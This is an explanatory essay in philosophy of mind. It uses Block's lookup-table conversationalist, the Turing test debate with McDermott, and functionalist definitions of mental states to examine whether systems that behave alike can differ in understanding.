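# Behavioural Equivalence and Understanding in the Philosophy of Mind

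## What it means for two systems to behave alike and differ in capacity

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, including inputs that neither ever receives. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether two such systems could differ mentally, so that one understands or reasons while the other does neither. Behaviourists, who define mental states by what a creature does or would do, have to say no. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that they could. He used "psychologism" for the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, and he held that a machine that conversed by looking up stored replies would lack intelligence however well it talked. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, can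 also allow internal differences to matter. Philosophers have proposed that the relevant internal difference, if there is one, lies in a system's functional organisation, the physical causes at work in it, an internal model of the subject matter, or an origin in the system's own activity.

People have strong, conflicting intuitions about minds, so it helps to begin with two machines that nobody thinks have minds.

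### Two adders

The table adder is a hypothetical device that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and prints their sum. Its maker worked out every sum beforehand and stored the 10,000 answers in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. When someone enters 47 and 85, the device goes to row 47, column 85, and prints the number there, 132.

The carrying adder adds the way children learn to at school. It also has a table, but with only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits (10 × 10), with or without a carry from the column to the right. For 47 and 85, it first looks up 7, 5 and no carry, where the entry is "write 2, carry 1". It then looks up 4, 8 and a carry, where the entry is "write 3, carry 1". No columns remain, so it writes the last carry in front, which again gives 132. The two devices give the same answer for all 10,000 permitted inputs.

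The table adder has no row for a three-digit number such as 347. Extending it to three digits requires a table of 1,000 × 1,000 answers, and somebody must work out and store the 990,000 that are new. For numbers of *n* digits the table needs 10²ⁿ answers, so ten-digit numbers would take a hundred billion billion. The carrying adder needs the same 200 entries as before, plus somewhere to put the third digit. If its maker gave it only two columns, it also stops at 99. But it can be extended with blank storage and another pass through the same routine, whereas adding blank storage to the table adder would not help it add larger numbers.

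A behaviourist can reply that this is a difference in behaviour, one that shows up once the range of inputs is wide enough. That may be correct for these two devices as they stand, but the maker of the table adder can always restore the agreement by filling in a bigger table. At each new limit, the two devices agree on every sum and still work differently. The carrying adder has limits too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out, a physical computer has finite memory, whereas Alan Turing's mathematical machine has unlimited memory. Both adders therefore have a largest sum, and no list of sums captures how they differ. We can describe the difference by saying what each would do with more memory, but that description refers to a part of the device.

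Block makes a similar point about people in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. He defines competence as idealised performance. Real people tire and die, but a person with unlimited memory and an overriding wish to continue could perhaps keep up a conversation for ever. This claim requires separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not entitled to that distinction because it depends on the system's internal structure.

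Unlike the other adder, the carrying adder reuses the same few entries for units, tens and hundreds, in an order that follows the way decimal numerals work. It still looks something up at every step, so it is not quite right to say that one adder looks things up and the other calculates.

### Four kinds of sameness

"They do the same thing" can mean at least four things about a pair of such devices.

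The weakest sense in which two systems can behave alike is that they have given the same answers whenever somebody checked. This proves little, because a faulty device that gets one of 10,000 sums wrong will pass a test of fifty different sums, picked at random, 99.5 per cent of the time. Nobody can try every input to a real program, which is why, as Pylyshyn notes in *What is Cognitive Science?*, computer scientists sometimes try to prove that a program always computes the function its designers intended.

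Observed performance can also hide what a system is able to do. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that transmits English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. An observer who doesn't know this would see that a double spike nearly always comes before a single one, and that the order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. The observer could easily write a program that reproduces this regularity and believe that it explained the box. But the single spike is *e*, the double spike is *i*, the longer pattern is *c*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words, the regularity would vanish without any change to the wiring.

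A stronger relation is sameness of dispositions, where a disposition is what a system would do if it received a certain input. Full behavioural equivalence is a relation of this kind. The two adders have the same dispositions for the numbers from 0 to 99, and would have them even if nobody ever switched them on. A test record is not the same as a disposition because, as Block remarks of conversational tests, a system may pass by accident, or fail for some extraneous reason while having the disposition to pass.

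Two systems with the same dispositions may follow different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. The adders are one example. Another, from Block, is a pair of machines that multiply decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Both compute the same input-output function, but with different programs.

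Finally, two systems may follow the same algorithm through different physical causes. Block uses the example of an AND gate, a component that outputs a 1 when both its inputs are 1 and a 0 otherwise. Engineers can make one from switches and an electromagnet. He describes another in which a cat, on seeing two mice released, strains at its leash hard enough to lift a gate and let a third mouse reach some cheese. The two AND gates are computationally equivalent because each is what he calls a primitive processor, and how it works is a question for electronics or zoology. On his account, primitive processors are the only computing devices that are computationally equivalent whenever they have the same inputs and outputs.

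The physical facts may also leave open which computation a system is performing. A gate might output 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 4 volts stands for 1 and 7 volts for 0, but if those values are swapped, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. So a complete description of the causes includes no logic or arithmetic until we add a rule for interpreting them.

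Cognitive scientists have names for part of this scale. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, calls two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function. Following Pylyshyn, he calls them strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same basic operations and the same way of encoding, storing and retrieving information. The two adders are only weakly equivalent, and only over their shared range. Strong equivalence does not require the same materials, so a carrying adder made of cogs could be strongly equivalent to one made of transistors.

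David Marr, who studied vision, drew related distinctions and also illustrated them with an adding machine. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists his three levels for a cash register: the theory of addition at the computational level, adding from the right and carrying at the algorithmic level, and wires and transistors at the level of implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that the computational level also covers why the system needs to compute that function, so the investigator has to study the mechanism's surroundings. A shop, for example, needs totals that don't depend on the order in which goods are rung up, and addition provides them. Three levels may be too few. In the earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) listed four, with a separate level for the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms.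 Pylyshyn's architecture belongs roughly at that level.

Neither of Dawson's two relations seems to be the right test for understanding. If Block is correct, weak equivalence is not enough. Strong equivalence seems too strict, because it would exclude minds that merely work differently from human ones. Block imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but whose psychology turns out to rest on quite different engineering. He says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". So a defender of psychologism has to say which internal differences matter.

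### Dispositions and capacities

Pull the fuse from the carrying adder and enter 47 and 85. Nothing comes out. The device has lost its disposition to print 132, yet most people would say that it can still add and merely lacks power. Block uses the word capacity for what survives. To a first approximation, he writes, a set of conditionals of this form specifies a disposition:

*if input i, then output o*

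and a set of this form specifies a capacity:

*if internal state s and input i, then output o.*

In the adder, *s* is an intact fuse. In a person, it would include working sense organs and muscles, and suitable beliefs and desires. A paralysed mathematician has no disposition to answer questions aloud but keeps the capacity, and so does a prisoner who pretends to be a fool because he thinks it safer.

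Block introduces the distinction to make behaviourism as defensible as possible. Older objections relied on cases where some special reason keeps a person's behaviour from matching their mental state. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that a man who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if he knows what it is and has no stronger reason to refrain. Such cases show that a mental state need not involve any particular disposition. They are much weaker objections to the claim that intelligence is a capacity, since someone who is paralysed or pretending still has that capacity. People can feign pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could feign intelligence perfectly in reply to any question.

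Block admits that his account of the second schema is sketchy, and he does not specify which internal states may take the place of *s*. Without some restriction, nearly everything has nearly every capacity. The table adder could add three-digit numbers if its internal state included a million stored answers, and a brick could add if its internal state were that of a computer. An intact fuse clearly lets the device use an ability it already has, while 990,000 new answers clearly give it a new ability. Extra blank storage is a less clear case, though it is natural to class it with the fuse because it contains no information about any sum.

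Read that way, the schema gives a precise sense in which the two adders behave alike and differ in capacity. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, they have the same dispositions and the same capacities. For larger numbers, the conditional "if there is blank storage and the input is 347 and 285, then the output is 632" is true of the carrying adder and false of the table adder. This reading requires looking inside the systems to know which parts are storage and which are the routine. Psychologism goes further, since Block claims that two systems could match in every behavioural capacity, over every input either could receive, and one of them still have no intelligence.

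### Turing's test and the polite convention

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. In the version that Block describes, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer in one room and a person in another for a fixed time, say an hour, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from a human and fail the test for that reason, so he took passing to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

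In practice the result depends a good deal on the judge. At the Boston Computer Museum in 1991, five of ten judges mistook a variant of ELIZA for a human. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, picks out key words and returns the user's own phrases inside stock sentences. Block, who was a referee, reports that the judges knew little about computers and mostly had no idea how to ask a tricky question. Dawson recounts that in 1972 forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews and did no better than chance at telling PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from real patients. These cases show that observed performance can be poor evidence, but they do not count against the idea that a reliable disposition to reply sensibly, whatever the judge might have typed, would be enough.

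Block therefore revises the proposal to remove the judge. The final version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He allows, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without using mental terms. He directs his argument about stored replies at this version.

Some of Turing's critics held that a machine does not think unless it has feelings and is aware of its own thoughts, however good its answers. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He wrote that people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead, and he saw no good reason not to extend it to a machine that talks as well as a person does.

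This argument has real force as an argument about evidence. We credit other people with thoughts because of what they do and say, and it would be arbitrary to demand stricter proof from a machine without giving a reason for the difference. But the convention concerns how we find out whether something thinks, and leaves open what thinking is. Similarly, a doctor may have only a thermometer to detect a fever, but the fever is a condition of the patient. We can extend the convention to a machine, then withdraw the credit without inconsistency if we open it and find only stored replies. A philosopher who accepts psychologism may also have no better everyday test than Turing's.

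Investigators can learn something about a system's internal workings by observing it from the outside. Dawson describes three kinds of evidence, all of which apply to the adders.

Errors are perhaps the most telling evidence. Damaging one of the table adder's answers makes exactly one sum go wrong. Damaging one entry in the carrying adder, so that 7 and 5 with no carry gives "write 3, carry 1", makes 155 sums go wrong. These are the 100 whose units digits are 7 and 5 in that order, and another 55 in which those digits meet in the tens column with no carry from the units. Timing is also evidence. The carrying adder should take longer as the numbers gain digits, while the table adder need not. Pylyshyn asks why a pocket calculator should be especially quick at the logarithm of 1, and one possible explanation is that the maker stored that answer in advance.

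The remaining kind of evidence comes from intermediate steps. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked a man to think aloud while he solved DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, an addition in which each letter stands for a digit. He took twenty minutes and 2,186 words. They wrote a program with 14 rules to match him, and it accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of the steps they could identify in his reasoning.

All of this evidence can be faked. A maker could give the table adder a delay that grows with the length of the numbers, or plant 155 matching errors in its table. If delays and spoken steps count as outputs, two systems that differ in them are not behaviourally equivalent. Anyone who claims equivalence therefore has to specify what counts as output, and for the adders only the printed sum does.

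### Kinds of understanding

Almost everyone would say that neither adder understands arithmetic. The carrying adder has the better method, but nothing in it corresponds to the reason for carrying, which is that ten units make one ten. A child who has learned the routine by rote may not grasp this reason either. The example therefore shows that systems that behave alike can differ internally in ways that affect what they could go on to do, but not that any such difference amounts to understanding. Whether it does may depend on the kind of understanding in question.

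Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, distinguishes several kinds of understanding. Semantic understanding is understanding what a word means or what someone has said. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so, for instance why a building collapsed. Objectual understanding is understanding a thing or a subject matter, such as New York City or organic chemistry. Hazlett doubts that the last two are distinct, since it is hard to imagine someone who understands an event but has no idea why or how it happened. Many epistemologists hold that both require grasping the explanatory connections between facts, which takes more than knowing each fact separately. Semantic understanding may require something else, since a person can understand every word of the sentence "the bridge fell because of metal fatigue" without knowing how metal fatigue happens.

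Hazlett's list also includes understanding what an experience is like, such as the taste of a fruit. That kind plainly involves consciousness, but it is less clear that the others do. People often report a feeling when something makes sense to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can produce that feeling as easily as a good one. Conspiracy theories often produce it. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. His argument concerns only the feeling, so someone could accept it and still maintain that no unconscious system understands anything. That further claim needs its own argument before anyone uses it to decide whether two systems that behave alike differ in understanding.

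## The lookup table that converses like a person

Block argues against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, a definition he calls the neo-Turing Test conception. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being more intelligent than someone else. To refute the definition, he needs a system that has this capacity but does not think, and he argues that behaviourism's earlier critics did not have one.

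Paralysed people and people who feign stupidity do not refute the definition, because they keep the capacity to reply. Chisholm and Geach's point about combinations of mental states also applies in reverse, since a person who is in no pain but wants above all to seem in pain may behave exactly like someone who is. But no combination that leaves out intelligence seems able to produce intelligent conversation, because it takes intelligence to work out what an intelligent person would say. Block's counterexample avoids this difficulty because it is a machine that finds its replies on a tape and has no mental states to combine.

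### The machine and the argument

Block starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. The number of such strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. He calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which one party, say the one who contributes every second sentence, always replies sensibly. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first sentence is "Let's see you talk nonsense". A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all the sensible strings. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them for a definite character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

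A judge types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

A second version stores the material as a tree. The programmers write one reply to every possible opening remark, then list under that reply every remark the judge might make next, and so on. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives an example in which the judge types that it is sunny today and the machine prints that the forecast was for rain. If the judge then admits to having lied, the machine replies, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" McDermott adds that the table must also store when each character appears. Otherwise the machine would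 divide 40,803 by 203 as quickly as it returned a greeting, and the judge would notice.

Block's argument then runs as follows.

1. If the neo-Turing conception is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. The string-searching machine has that capacity, provided the programmers have done their job.
3. The machine is not intelligent. In Block's phrase, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
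4. So the neo-Turing conception is false.
5. An intelligent person could have the same behavioural capacities as such a machine. The two would differ in how they produced their replies, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. That is psychologism.

The fifth step requires a machine that matches a real person, and Block concedes that he has only described one that talks sensibly. He thinks this is easy to fix, since the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

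### Whose intelligence is it?

Nearly everyone accepts the third step, but it is less clear why the machine lacks intelligence. Block's first explanation is that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. If the machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation, and the team could reasonably credit that programmer with the cleverness.

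He compares the machine with a man who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Using a method he got from a comic book, the man copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the reply, and copies that back onto the first. Anyone watching would think him a genius, but the grandmasters are in effect playing each other.

A two-way radio also emits sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions. The programmers of Block's machine never hear them and have finished their work before the judge begins. For this reason, Block holds that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly and the radio does not. He needs this contrast because if the machine lacked the capacity too, the definition would not count it as intelligent, and it would not be a counterexample.

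McDermott rejects the contrast. If an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answers the judge over a wire, that is plainly cheating. A vast crowd of actors could instead record a reply to every remark the judge might make next, and the judge would hear whichever recording fits. The actors could work two or three remarks ahead, and eventually record replies for the whole hour before it starts. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, and concludes that a table written by thinking authors is only a transmission line with a long delay.

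Block replies in a footnote by imagining that a cosmic accident produces the same machine. This machine would transmit nobody's thoughts, but he holds that it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". If he is right, the programmers explain why the programmed machine's replies are clever, but its simple processing explains why it is unintelligent.

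Block's argument faces the objection that, by the same reasoning, every machine with intelligent designers would merely echo their intelligence. Block replies that people who build an intelligent machine will presumably give it general methods of learning and solving problems, and that what it does with those methods will be its own achievement. Our intelligence is no less ours because our parents had a large part in producing it. McDermott rejects Block's conclusion but agrees on this point. A game-playing program may find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen, so it cannot have copied that discovery from the programmer.

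### Has Block changed the meaning of the word?

We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, so a critic may suspect that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence" by adding a condition about inner workings. Block answers with the example of the chess player. When we learn how the man chose his moves, we withdraw our judgement that he is a genius, but we don't think we have given "genius" a new meaning. The ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Block also appeals to Putnam's view of words for natural kinds, on which something may have all the familiar signs of gold, for example, and not be gold.

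That appeal invites a charge of chauvinism. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, it seems to exclude creatures that work differently, and they could fairly reply that we lack their "shmintelligence". Block rejects this exclusion, using Martians as an example. Suppose humans store information as English sentences and reason with rules that apply to English. Martians first translate what they hear into an artificial language that makes each sentence's logical form plain, so they need simpler rules but have the extra work of translating. Both can draw inferences from what they hear. Block's psychologism requires only that intelligent behaviour not come from certain kinds of processing, such as string-searching, so it allows for more than one kind that does produce intelligent behaviour.

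Block says the machine lacks "richness". He suggests that richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and wishes he could say more. He does not need to say more to refute a definition. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. But a counterexample of this kind is little help with systems that are more complex than a string-searcher but not much like a person.

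Another objection is that people might turn out to be string-searchers. Block compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block can similarly grant that the machine would be intelligent if human thought worked the same way, because he thinks human thought doesn't. If it did, someone would have had to record his arguments and a reader's responses to them long ago, and put them in that reader's brain. In a footnote he leans towards a stricter view, on which string-searching falls below the minimum required for the word "intelligence" to apply, much as no discovery could show that tigers are ideas. On that view, discovering that people are string-searchers would show that they are as unintelligent as the machine.

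### Does the fault lie in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who allowed that internal processes may be chaotic as far as psychology is concerned. If Ben-Yami is right, the fifth step of Block's argument fails because the machine and the person do not match in behaviour.

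One place to look for such a fault is current affairs, since a tape made last year has nothing on it about this week's news. Block answers that someone can be intelligent without knowing the news. The programmers could write replies for a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or keep updating the tape.

Another possible fault is that the machine's words have no connection with anything around it. It can print a good sentence about a red cup, but it cannot pick the cup up or notice that it is missing. Block responds by extending the machine to a robot. Suppose Martian eyes work like film cameras and deliver pictures made of a million black and white dots. Nobody would deny that Martians think just because their eyes have limited resolution. Yet there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a finite number, so the number of sequences the eyes could deliver in an hour is also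 finite. A table could therefore, in principle, list every sequence of sensations and give a movement for each. The robot would find the cup, pass it to whoever asked, and complain if it was broken.

The machine also stops after an hour. Block notes that people stop too, and that few could get through a ninety-year test. He then imagines programmers who keep extending the strings during the conversation, without learning what the judge has said, and reuse tape the machine has already passed. This machine need not stop, and it still works by matching strings.

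Ben-Yami's diagnosis is therefore more plausible for the typing machine than for the robot. To defend it against every version, he would need to find a fault in behaviour that no addition to the table could repair. A fault that shows up only when we learn how the robot chose its movements would be a fault in its processing, as psychologism predicts.

### The size of the table

Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and makes 50 remarks in the hour. The tree has 1,000 branches after the first turn, a million after the second, and 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, after the 50th. The machine's replies add no branches, because the tree needs only one reply for each remark. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each atom stored one reply, the table would run out of room at the 27th remark. Halving the judge's choices to 500 at each turn would still leave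 about 10¹³⁵ branches.

A real judge has far more than 1,000 remarks available. Block takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If the two parties exchange 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree version needs only 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if half the sentences are the judge's. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and counts roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn. Over 50 turns, this makes about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ (he gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, a multiplication error).

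The idea behind these calculations goes back at least to Descartes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he held that no machine could in practice have enough different organs to act in every situation in life as reason makes us act.

Block argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the table, because the neo-Turing conception is meant to tell us what intelligence is. If intelligence just is the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could possibly have that capacity and lack intelligence, so a merely possible machine is enough to refute the claim. One could instead treat the conception as a law of human psychology, which would need to hold only where human psychology does. Block replies that the obstacles to his machine come from physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tape might fit inside a human head, and people could still think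 as they do now. The supposed law would then be false in a world with our psychology.

This reply works against a definition of thinking, but Turing may not have offered one. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks. The table's size matters for that claim, because it lets us be sure that anything that talks well for an hour in our universe isn't searching a complete table of conversations. Block's machine then gives us no reason to doubt that it thinks. His argument is therefore much stronger against behaviourism than against the use of conversation as evidence of thought.

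Block also suggests that a feasible version might exist. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and combine a smaller set of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. People get bored and ramble, so the machine would not need to be perfect. McDermott objects that the tricks must either be trivial and hardly shrink the table, or be sophisticated. For instance, the program could store a name the judge gives and insert it later, instead of having a separate subtree for every possible name. That saves a lot of space, but once the program also tracks topics, grammar and what the judge already knows, its designers are doing artificial intelligence research, and nobody can assume that the result is stupid.

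### Does intelligence require compactness?

Block reports that Daniel Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Resource use grows exponentially when each further step multiplies it. In the example with 1,000 remarks, going from 25 turns to 50 increases the table from 10⁷⁵ branches to 10¹⁵⁰. A method whose resource use grew with the square of the number of turns would need only four times as much for 50 turns as for 25.

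Block first answers that this amendment concedes psychologism, since it places a condition on how the system produces its replies. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation, some variant of his machine may qualify. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, since for all we know our own methods would also explode on long enough tasks.

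Block also describes a machine that computes the path of every elementary particle in your body to predict which keys you would press. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation need not cause a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks this machine computes particle paths to mimic your thinking and does no thinking of its own. He admits he has not fully argued for this, and the case is much less clear than that of the string-searcher.

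Compactness could still be good evidence of intelligence without being part of what intelligence is. On this view, a system could reason even if it were larger than it needed to be. A small program that talks well about anything has no room for a separate entry for each conversation, so it must reuse some parts in many conversations, as the carrying adder reuses its 200 entries. We can then ask whether those parts do anything like reasoning.

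McDermott uses the relation between compact programs and tables to argue against Block. He assumes that a computer model of Aunt Bertha could have beliefs and other mental states, leaving conscious experience aside. The model reads a remark, reacts to it using its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge, and repeats the process. Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing its results. Such software could replace the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every remark the judge might type. Within each branch, the remark and the model's stored knowledge are both fixed, so the software can compute the reply in advance and store it. It can then do the same for the next remark.

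When it has covered the whole hour, only a table remains. The model's record that her husband's name is Herb has disappeared, but "Herb" is the stored reply in a vast number of branches. The program has given the same replies throughout. McDermott asks at what point it stopped being intelligent, and sees no plausible answer. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table.

However, the loss could be gradual. After ten rounds of rewriting, the program looks up its first ten replies and works out the rest. Someone who accepts psychologism can say that it thinks only from the eleventh reply onwards, and that each further round removes a little more thinking.

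Another difficulty is where the stored replies come from. McDermott says the rewriting is mindless, but to fill in a branch the software has to compute how the model would react to that remark, which is the same work the model did when it answered the judge directly. If that work was thinking, the model has thought through every possible conversation before the judge sits down. McDermott rejected a table made by thinking actors because it only transmits their thoughts after a delay, and by the same rule this table only records the model's thoughts.

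## How functionalism draws the line between behaviour and mind

McDermott's argument depends on whether a program keeps its mental states when software rewrites it as a table, and so on what it takes to have a mental state. Behaviourists define mental states as dispositions to act in certain ways given certain sensory inputs. Functionalists include other mental states among both the inputs and the outputs. For them, wanting an ice cream disposes someone to enter further mental states as well as to act, and its effects depend on the person's existing mental states as well as on sensory inputs. Block concludes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that some possible systems have minds by the behaviourist's standard but not by the functionalist's.

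### Defining mental states all at once

Definitions of this kind can be circular. Pain tends to cause worry, so a definition of pain has to mention worry, and a definition of worry has to mention pain. David Lewis avoided the circle with a method he had set out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces the method with a story in which a detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but the story gives each name a role. Once they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

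A toy theory of injury, adapted from one of Block's, shows how the method works for mental states. It has three mental terms.

1. Skin damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes a cry of "ouch" and causes worry.
3. Worry causes a wrinkled brow.
4. Pain and worry together cause a desire for help.
5. The desire for help causes a call to the doctor.

Join the five statements into one long sentence and replace each mental term with a variable: *x* for pain, *y* for worry and *z* for the desire for help. Leave the words for inputs and outputs alone. Then claim that something fits the description:

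*There are three different states x, y and z such that skin damage causes x; x causes "ouch" and y; y causes a wrinkled brow; x and y together cause z; and z causes a call to the doctor.*

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. If T(*x*, *y*, *z*) abbreviates everything after "such that", the definitions are:

- S is in pain if and only if there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*), and S is in *x*.
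- S is worried if and only if there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*), and S is in *y*.
- S wants help if and only if there are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*), and S is in *z*.

No mental word appears on the right-hand side of any definition, so the circle has gone.

Two hypothetical devices each have artificial skin, a rubber brow, a recorded "ouch" and a telephone. In one, damage to the skin closes a switch that plays the recording and closes a second switch, which wrinkles the brow. A third switch dials the doctor, and it closes only when the other two are closed. In the other device, a single switch does all three jobs. The two devices behave alike whether or not the skin is damaged, but only the three-switch device satisfies the Ramsey sentence, because the single-switch device has no separate state that both wrinkles the brow and helps to cause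 the call.

Nobody would say that the three-switch device is in pain. Block makes this point about his own version, and it shows that the toy theory is much too simple. Functionalists hold that there is a far richer theory that gives correct definitions.

Lewis thought common sense already gave us a theory of mental states. He would collect all the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how mental states relate to sensory stimuli, to movements and to each other. A few may be false, so he requires only that most of them hold. He compares the theory to a detective's account of a murder, which still identifies the murderers if it gets one time wrong.

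### Which theory to use

The method turns any theory of mental states into a set of definitions, so functionalists still have to choose a theory. Their choice determines how much detail two systems must have in common to be in the same mental state.

Hilary Putnam's machine functionalism, from the 1960s, takes the theory to be a machine table, which lists what a machine does and which state it enters next for each combination of state and input. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, describes a two-state machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. If it receives a one in S1, it prints "Odd" and goes into S2. If it receives a one in S2, it prints "Even" and returns to S1. The table fully specifies S1 as a functional state.

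Gears or transistors could realise S1. Block adds that even an immaterial soul could operate the machine if it followed the table. Functionalists used this multiple realisability to argue against the view that pain is a type of brain state, since a creature without a brain might realise the same table. Differences in material alone don't establish this conclusion. Wood and metal at the same temperature differ in structure but have the same average molecular energy, so temperature can still be a physical property. Functionalists claim that no interesting physical property seems to be shared by all possible realisations of S1 and by nothing else.

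Lewis accepted multiple realisability but still identified human pain with a neural state, because he used "pain" for whatever occupies the causal role of pain in a given species. Block compares this to "the winning number", which may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Whether "pain" refers to the role or to the state that occupies it, the role is what a human in pain has in common with a Martian in pain.

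Machine functionalism sets a strict standard because a machine is in only one of its table states at a time. A person with a headache who believes it is raining must therefore be in a different state from a person with the same headache who believes it is dry. Commonsense functionalism, Lewis's view, requires only the relations that everybody knows about. Psychofunctionalism, Block's name for a third version, takes its theory from scientific psychology, so two systems may also have to match in how they store memories or process sentences. A commonsense functionalist has to describe inputs and outputs in terms of visible objects and movements, whereas a psychofunctionalist may use signals in nerve cells.

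The choice between commonsense functionalism and psychofunctionalism affects which creatures count as having beliefs. Block imagines Martians who get on well with people but have a different psychology. If they fit the commonsense platitudes about the mind, commonsense functionalism implies that they have beliefs, but a psychofunctionalism based on human psychology implies that they lack beliefs of our kind.

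### Does everything have every organisation?

The functionalist distinction between behaviour and mind assumes that a system either has a given functional organisation or lacks it. Some philosophers have argued that this assumption is empty because almost anything has any organisation we like. Block illustrates the worry with a bucket of water. If someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice, we can call its physical condition at the first shout S1 and the heat it gives off then "Odd", and its condition at the second shout S2 and the heat it gives off then "Even". The bucket then seems to have followed the table of the odd-even machine.

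In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of functionalism, generalised the trick into a theorem. An ordinary physical object such as a rock is never in the same total condition twice. Suppose we want it to run a program that goes through states A, B, A and B, spending a minute in each. We define A as "the condition in minute one or the condition in minute three", and B as "the condition in minute two or the condition in minute four". The rock then passes through the required states. John Searle similarly argued that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as the word processor WordStar. If they are right, a functionalist has to accept that rocks and walls have any mind that consists in running a program.

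The usual reply is that a machine table consists of conditionals about what the system would do in each state with each input, including inputs it never received, and the labels on the bucket don't specify what would have followed a different input. This reply rules out the bucket, but it is not enough, because it doesn't rule out a device made of a pointer and a strip of paper printed with "Odd, Even, Odd, Even" and so on. The pointer moves one place whenever someone enters a one and displays the word it reaches. If we call the pointer's even-numbered positions, starting from zero, S1, and its odd-numbered positions S2, then every conditional in the table is true of this device until the strip runs out, whatever anyone enters and whenever they enter it.

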